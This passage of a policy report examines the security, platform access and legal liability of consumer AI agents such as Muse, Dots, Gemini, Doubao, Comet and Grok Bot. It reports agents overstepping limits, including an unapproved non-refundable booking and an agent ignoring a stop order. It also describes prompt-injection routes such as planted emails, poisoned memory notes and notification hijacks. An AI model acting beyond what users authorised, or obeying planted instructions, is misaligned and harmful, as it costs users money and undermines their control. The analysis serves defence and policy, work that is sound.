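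Meta now pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw in Muse, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. These rewards give researchers a good reason to look for weaknesses, but users can't infer from them how many remain.

Google calls Gemini's spending limit a "hard" cap but also writes that Gemini is "designed to stay within your budget", so it is unclear whether the payment system would reject a larger charge or the limit depends only on the model's behavior. Users can choose "Always allow" for routine actions, such as adding cereal to a shopping cart. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action in a scheduled task if they are offline, and advises them not to schedule anything sensitive.

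OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, and rules set by the user. Those rules can't loosen the limits on a Dot that has no assigned task. Such a Dot can still save private notes from its background research, and a note based on a planted email might influence it later, when it can act. OpenAI says its usual safety checks apply to anything a Dot does with its findings. Users have little chance of spotting a bad note because, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* points out, they can't view or edit individual memories. Disconnecting an app doesn't delete what the Dot has already saved from it.

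Some of OpenAI's other controls also have gaps. Dots share app permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so an agent can use access that someone once gave a chatbot. ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval and a biometric check, but a Dot can also make approved purchases with cards that shops have on file. OpenAI has nonetheless expanded access quickly. At the end of September, Dots were an optional beta for large organisations, off by default. On 2 December, OpenAI turned them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise and released them to Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

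Apple's Siri has a narrower route into other apps, a system called App Intents, through which it can request only the actions that developers have defined, such as adding an item to a list. However, Siri can also read the screen, except in apps that the user has excluded, and this exposes it to text from anyone who can message the user.

Most of the evidence for these protections comes from the companies selling the products. Google says its own red teams regularly test its sandbox. Reuters' tests of Muse showed which messages it could read but not how well Sentinel stops an attacker. Employees' reports about Muse, including the Airbnb booking, suggest that its approval system sometimes fails, though the employees may have been using unreleased versions. A good independent test would let outsiders attack the complete products and measure how much each layer helps. Gray Swan's November contest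 comes closer to this.

### Approval by habit

All these products rely on users to approve important actions, and people often approve things without much thought. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption, compared with a third of Firefox's. They clicked past fewer of the warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

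People therefore don't ignore every warning, and a warning's type and design seem to matter. Encryption warnings are probably the closest comparison with an agent's requests, because most appear on harmless sites and users learn that clicking through is usually safe. But we can't tell from an old study of browsers how often people approve harmful requests from agents.

Users could get into the habit of approving requests without reading them because harmful ones are rare. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. On average, the user will see one harmful request every 100 days, among about 2,000 harmless ones. If by then the user reads only one request in ten and approves the rest unread, the harmful one has a 90 percent chance of getting through.

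The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals can create an illusion of oversight when users click through them. Companies could reduce this problem by asking only before actions that are expensive or hard to undo. An "always allow" option may also help, if users choose it only for things like cereal. Ordinary software should take the exact recipient, message and price from the tool call and show them in the request. If the model writes the request, a planted instruction can change the wording, as Or Yair's attack on Gemini showed.

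Tom's Guide suggests telling a Dot that a budget doesn't give it permission to buy and that approving one message doesn't cover later ones. These instructions are sensible, but if a model has to remember and interpret them, they could fail the way Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent did. A company can make these limits much more reliable by enforcing them in the software that sends messages and payments.

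### Permitted actions that are still wrong

An agent can respect every limit and still do the wrong thing. It can send a document to the wrong Anna in the user's contacts, or buy a charger within budget that doesn't fit the user's laptop. CaMeL's interpreter would allow both actions if the plan contained them. Meta says the Rule of Two doesn't protect against hallucinations or other agent mistakes either.

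Software can catch some of these errors by checking facts. It could compare a booking with the calendar or ask which Anna the user meant. But software can't easily determine whether a polite refusal will offend the user's brother, or whether now is a good time to cancel an insurance policy. For such decisions, the agent can prepare a draft for the user to read before anything happens, though reviewing drafts reduces the time the agent saves.

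### How much usefulness to give up

When a company removes a permission, it also prevents some legitimate tasks. An agent that reads email only from trusted senders can't read a message from a new landlord, and one that can't send anything has to leave every reply to its owner. Developers could grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards, but this is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Shivam notes that even deciding which actions need approval is still a challenge.

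Supporters of broad access can argue that if official agents are too restricted, people may switch to something like OpenClaw, where they can turn off the safeguards. This is a good reason to offer safe ways to do popular tasks, but a weaker reason to give an agent broad access by default, since most people never need every permission at once.

Strong protection may also come to interfere less with an assistant's work. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, adding CaMeL generally caused stronger models to fail fewer additional tasks than weaker ones, with some exceptions. A company could also vary the protection by task, requiring a fixed plan for anything involving money or private documents but letting the agent improvise when it compares hotels without access to the user's accounts. The user would then notice the restrictions mainly in tasks where a mistake could do serious harm.

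### On the device or in the cloud

Whether a model runs on the user's device or in the cloud affects who can see private data and what a misled agent can reach. A model on a phone can summarise messages without sending them to a company. But it is usually smaller than the models in data centres, and it can still follow planted instructions, as RSAC's tests of Apple's on-device model showed. An agent on a personal computer may be able to reach years of files unless a sandbox blocks access.

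A cloud agent with its own virtual machine has no automatic access to those files. It can work while the user's phone is off, and the provider can repair a fault for everyone at once. But the provider also holds a great deal of private data, so a serious breach could expose many people. Users lose part of the protection if they also install a desktop app and give it broad permissions, as some Muse users did on their Macs.

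Meta can technically still access the data in Muse's virtual machines. AI Central reports that company policy restricts employees' access, but no encryption prevents it. Meta has announced a Confidential VM that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Signal, is designing it, and Meta has promised independent audits but given no date. Encrypting the machine might not be enough, because Muse sends limited data out of it to run the model, as Sheasha acknowledges. Meta would have to protect that data as well.

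Apple combines the two approaches by processing some requests on the device and sending others to Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in 2024. Apple says these servers don't keep users' data after answering, and it lets outside researchers inspect the servers' software. This offers more protection than a promise about employees' behaviour, but an assistant can still send data to the wrong person after a request has been processed. Processing more on the device would favour people who can afford a recent phone, since older phones often lack the memory to run a capable model.

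## Who may connect an assistant, and who answers for it

Even when a user grants an assistant every available permission, the maker of an app, a website or an operating system can block it. Since November 2025, companies have fought over this in China, in the US courts and in Brussels. Those that want to block assistants cite security, but many also sell a competing assistant or earn money when people use their apps directly. If an assistant gets access and makes a costly mistake, the user may well have to bear the loss.

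### The Doubao phone

In December 2025 the Chinese manufacturer ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's assistant Doubao built into the operating system. Doubao could read the screen, simulate taps and switch between apps, so it could operate apps whose makers had never built a connector for it. The phone sold out immediately, according to Kenh14's *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*.

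Other companies' apps soon began restricting Doubao users. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, ended sessions and warned of an abnormal login environment. Banking apps refused transfers until the user switched Doubao off, and Alipay, Taobao, JD.com and others blocked logins. Kenh14 attributes the speed of the reaction to automatic fraud detection. WeChat's software tracks how people swipe, scroll and pause, and treats unusual behaviour as suspicious. Such software may mistake an agent ordering dinner for a thief controlling the phone remotely.

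ByteDance said that Doubao acted only with the user's explicit consent and paused for passwords and payments. This probably did little to reassure banks, which would have had to trust ByteDance's claim.

A consumer version followed on 14 September 2026, with phone control still in beta (TechNode, *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls*, 2026). *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ByteDance now sought permission to operate other companies' apps, but the apps still blocked the assistant. Under ByteDance's new Screen Automation Execution Protocol, Doubao does not operate an app if its developer has refused, and developers can refuse at any time.

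When a 30-day consultation on the protocol ended in mid-October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026). A week later the number was 155, according to 최's *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동*. Tencent (66), Alibaba (23), Kuaishou (14) and Meituan (11) accounted for almost three quarters of the 155.

Tencent and Alibaba have their own assistants, Yuanbao and Qwen, and the makers of the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused, so rivalry probably played a part. Rivalry is a less convincing explanation for the banks and telecoms companies on the list. Doubao has begun to restrict its own use of banking, payment and lending apps. 최 notes that an agent could expose a verification code in a text message, and that a mistaken share trade is hard to reverse. It is also unclear whether the bank, the user, the AI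 company or the phone maker would be responsible.

The companies set these limits themselves. Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and led ByteDance and Alibaba to disable customised agents in Doubao and Qwen, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). Those rules address how an AI service imitates a person, not whether it may operate someone's banking app.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

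Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon says the two companies agreed to pause such shopping in 2024, but that Perplexity resumed it and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of covertly accessing customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports both positions. Both could be right, since a shop can lose advertising income to agents and also have good reason to object to one that hides what it is.

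In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent, Comet, from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban on 4 August. Under the Act, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least 5,000 dollars within a year. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed. They held that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because Comet needs the user's direction to shop. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

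Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That decision settled only the temporary ban, and Amazon could still win the suit itself in the San Francisco federal court where it filed.

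Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, but the judges gave only a preliminary view of the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and Amazon can still try other legal arguments. The judges also did not order Amazon to admit Comet, so the company can try to block the agent by technical means, as WeChat did with Doubao. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in writing that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

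The ruling may have a drawback for users. If they are the ones who access Amazon when an agent logs in for them, a court might also hold them responsible for what the agent does there. The Ninth Circuit did not decide that question.

### Opening Android to other assistants

Google makes both Android and Gemini, and Gemini can use phone functions that other assistants can't. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for very large platforms, requires Google to give competitors the same access for free. In January 2026 the European Commission began specifying what this means for AI, and on 16 July it adopted a binding decision.

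The decision covers 11 functions, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups: starting the assistant, gathering context, acting in apps, and using the phone's computing resources. With the user's consent, a competing assistant will be able to respond to a spoken wake word while the display is off, see what is on the screen, and operate other apps in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Google has until 1 August 2027 to provide nearly all of this, and another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

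Google may require certification for five of the functions, including operating apps through the screen and reading notifications. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), a certifier can check whether the assistant:

- confirms what the user wants before sensitive or irreversible actions
- keeps accidental disclosure of data to a minimum
- meets basic standards of app security
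- resists attacks that would override the user's intentions.

Gemini has to meet the same conditions. Users can waive certification for a particular assistant on their own phone. The other six functions, including continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, need the user's consent but no certificate.

Google objects that the decision gives outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions" without the checks that phone makers now carry out. Its post *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* also says that the Commission discounted extensive evidence of harm to users, but doesn't present that evidence. The danger is real, though. The Hacker News points out that SafeBreach's researcher hijacked Gemini through notifications, which the decision opens to certified assistants. But the attack also shows that the assistant Google controls was not safe.

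The Commission's draft of April 2026 had no certification scheme, so Google's complaints appear to have had some effect. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), a commentary on the decision, argues that the Commission conceded too much. The five functions are almost exactly the ones a competitor needs most, and Google runs the scheme that determines who gets them. Some of the conditions are too vague to test, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". A certifier might therefore reject a safe assistant, which could hurt competition, or pass an unsafe one, which could hurt security.

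On 29 September Google said it had appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. It has also asked the court to suspend some obligations until the court rules, but reportedly only those in a separate decision about search data, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google therefore still has to prepare Android for the 2027 deadline or risk a fine of up to 10 percent of its global revenue.

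Apple, by contrast, decided to launch iOS 27 in the EU without its new Siri AI. It said the law would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", and proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent. The Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, and instead asked for a blanket exemption. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) gives both accounts. For now, European iPhone owners miss the assistant's benefits but also avoid its risks.

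### Fewer companies with access, or more competition

If a platform reserves deep access for its own assistant, fewer companies can read people's messages and control their phones, but users who want an assistant with that access have to use the platform's. Opening access to other companies gives users a choice but increases the number of companies that could misuse the access or fail to protect it.

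The best evidence for restricting access comes from Muse, which could read Signal messages on Android and the Mac but was blocked by the iPhone's limits. A platform that makes such access impossible protects people who misunderstand a permission screen and people who never see one, such as the user's friends.

The argument for openness starts with the platform's market power. About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, and the Commission says many of the key functions are available almost exclusively to Gemini, so a company that built a more private or more secure assistant could not offer the same help. Platforms may also have reasons other than safety for excluding competitors. According to Macfarlanes, the Commission fined Google 890 million euros in July 2026 for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers on Google Play. The Commission is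 also investigating Meta for restricting other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp.

If security stays the same, dividing users among more companies makes a breach more likely but reduces the number of people each one affects. Suppose that 100 million people use one assistant, which has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious breach affecting all of them. On average, two million people a year are affected. If the same people are divided equally among ten equally secure assistants, the average is still two million. The chance of at least one breach in a year rises from 2 to 18 percent, but each breach affects 10 million people instead of 100 million.

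Open access therefore makes breaches more frequent but smaller, as long as the new assistants are as secure as the old one. It leaves users worse off on average if small companies protect data less well, or if people run several assistants at once. Certification could help with weak protection at small companies, but Google will write the test, subject to the Commission's limits, and a test written by an independent body would be more credible.

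App makers could also have a say, as Signal has demanded. ByteDance's protocol lets a developer exclude Doubao from a whole app. The Android decision includes a way for apps to hide sensitive views from an assistant operating them, but Google can choose whether developers may block automation in parts of an app. A developer's veto protects private conversations but also lets a shop or payment service keep out a competitor's agent. A regulator could allow vetoes for messaging and banking apps but ask a shop to justify one.

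### Terms that make the user responsible

In November 2026 Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, could phone businesses for paying subscribers. It could work through phone menus, wait on hold, negotiate bills and book appointments, and the user could follow a live transcript. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that the terms of service made the user legally responsible for the calls, including compliance with laws on recording and robocalls.

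Few users know these laws, and one who asks an agent to haggle over an internet bill by phone probably doesn't think of them. California, for example, generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to its recording, while many other states require only one person's consent. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the federal law on robocalls.

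When the agent itself is at fault, the provider is usually in a better position than the user to prevent the harm and to pay for it. Users can't inspect the model or change how it speaks on the phone. xAI can test the agent on thousands of calls, correct a fault for everyone and spread the cost of rare failures across all subscribers. There is still a reasonable case for holding users responsible, since they choose the task, benefit from the result and may give misleading instructions. If a provider had to pay for every misunderstood errand, it would charge more or refuse useful tasks.

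The terms also don't bind people who never accepted them, so a restaurant that loses money because an agent made false bookings could still try to sue the provider.

A user may find it hard to recover a loss caused by an assistant, such as the non-refundable Airbnb booking that a Meta employee attributed to Muse. A US federal law of 2000 recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" if the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person concerned. The employee could argue that they never authorised the booking, but Airbnb could answer that it came from the employee's account, through software the employee had connected.

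US law also limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. This protection generally does not apply if the account holder gave someone the means to pay and that person went beyond the account holder's instructions. It is unclear how this exception applies to an AI agent, or to an agent that a stranger has misled with a planted instruction. The user could also turn to Meta, but would have to deal with Meta's terms.

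### The Irish case about other people's data

In late October 2026, X, Musk's social media company, began training AI models on data that the Grok Bot agent had collected about third parties. This includes a holiday photo that someone sends to a friend who uses the agent, and personal information the agent finds on the internet. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the whole EU, expressed serious concerns and asked X to suspend this use. X confirmed that it had done so, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*.

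The regulator does not object to agents themselves, but its commissioner Dale Sunderland distinguishes between an agent's work for its user and the later use of the data for training. A user who asks Grok Bot to sort holiday photos has their own purpose for doing so, but that request does not mean the people in the photos have agreed to help train a model.

X suspended the training at the regulator's request, without a fine or a final decision. According to Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*, X had already stopped using certain European data to train Grok in 2024, and the regulator opened another inquiry in April 2025. The regulator can fine a company up to 4 percent of its global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data*. X nevertheless started the new training before answering questions, so the earlier cases evidently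 did not deter it. The regulator is also talking to a second company, which it has not named, about similar plans.

This approach only partly helps someone like the sister whose Signal message reached Muse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal purposes, so in Europe she would struggle to use it against her own sister. The exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the agent, but the agent has read her message even if the company never trains a model on it.

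### Laws that apply to personal agents

No single law sets out what a personal agent may do or who pays for its mistakes. The table lists the main rules as of December 2026, along with one abandoned proposal.

| Rule | Status | What it means for a personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | applies since August 2025 | makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks |
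| EU AI Act: transparency | applies since August 2026 | people must be told that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | adopted, does not apply yet | requires logs and human oversight, but only for certain uses such as hiring |
| GDPR | in force | the provider needs a legal basis for using personal data |
| New EU Product Liability Directive | covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects |
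| EU AI Liability Directive | proposal withdrawn in 2025 | would have made it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI |
| California's AB 316 | in force since January 2026 | a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously |
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents |

The AI Act does little to prevent an assistant from getting an ordinary errand wrong. An agent that phones a restaurant in Europe has to make clear that it is an AI. But the Act's requirements for logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which would not normally include an assistant that books travel or sorts private email. Providers mostly decide for themselves whether such products have confirmation steps and spending caps.

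The new product liability rules will be more useful to some victims. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. When a case is very technical, a court can presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, even if the product was safe when the customer first got it. It is just as liable to the victim when an attacker exploited the defect.

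But these rules do not cover purely financial losses. If an agent deleted someone's family photos, the owner might have a claim, but someone left with an unwanted Airbnb booking would have to rely on contract law. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include OpenClaw when people download it from its non-profit foundation.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. The lawsuits over users' deaths may help settle when a chatbot counts as a defective product, but they concern advice and companionship, and courts may treat a mistaken purchase differently. In California, AB 316 removes one defense but creates no new right to compensation, so the victim still has to show that somebody was at fault or sold a defective product.

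### Incidents that no one has to report

Several laws require companies to report certain failures, but each has a threshold that most accidents with personal agents would not reach.

Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 covers even more serious events, such as a death or injury caused by a developer's loss of control over a model. A deleted inbox or a wrong booking would not qualify under either law.

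The GDPR comes closer, because it usually requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering that a security failure has exposed or destroyed personal data. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. This rule would have applied in Europe if Muse had really sent one customer's bank balance to another. It would not have applied if the model had invented the balance, even though the customer would have seen the same message and might have acted on it.

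Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Microsoft would probably not have had to report EchoLeak under this rule, because it knew of no attacks on customers.

None of these rules requires a company to report how often its agent buys the wrong thing, writes to the wrong person or ignores an order to stop. The public learned about Muse's unwanted actions because Reuters obtained posts from inside Meta. The AI Incident Database collects cases from public sources, so it can't include those that companies keep private. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks the agent has carried out.

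A reporting duty for consumer agents would need a threshold, since a company with a billion users can't report every minor error, such as a misplaced calendar entry. Companies could have to report actions that the user had not authorised and could not undo, and give totals for lesser errors. Each report could include which permission the agent used, whether the user had approved the action and how many other people had the same problem. Companies may object that these details would help attackers, but a regulator could receive them in confidence and publish them after the problem is fixed, much as security researchers already do.
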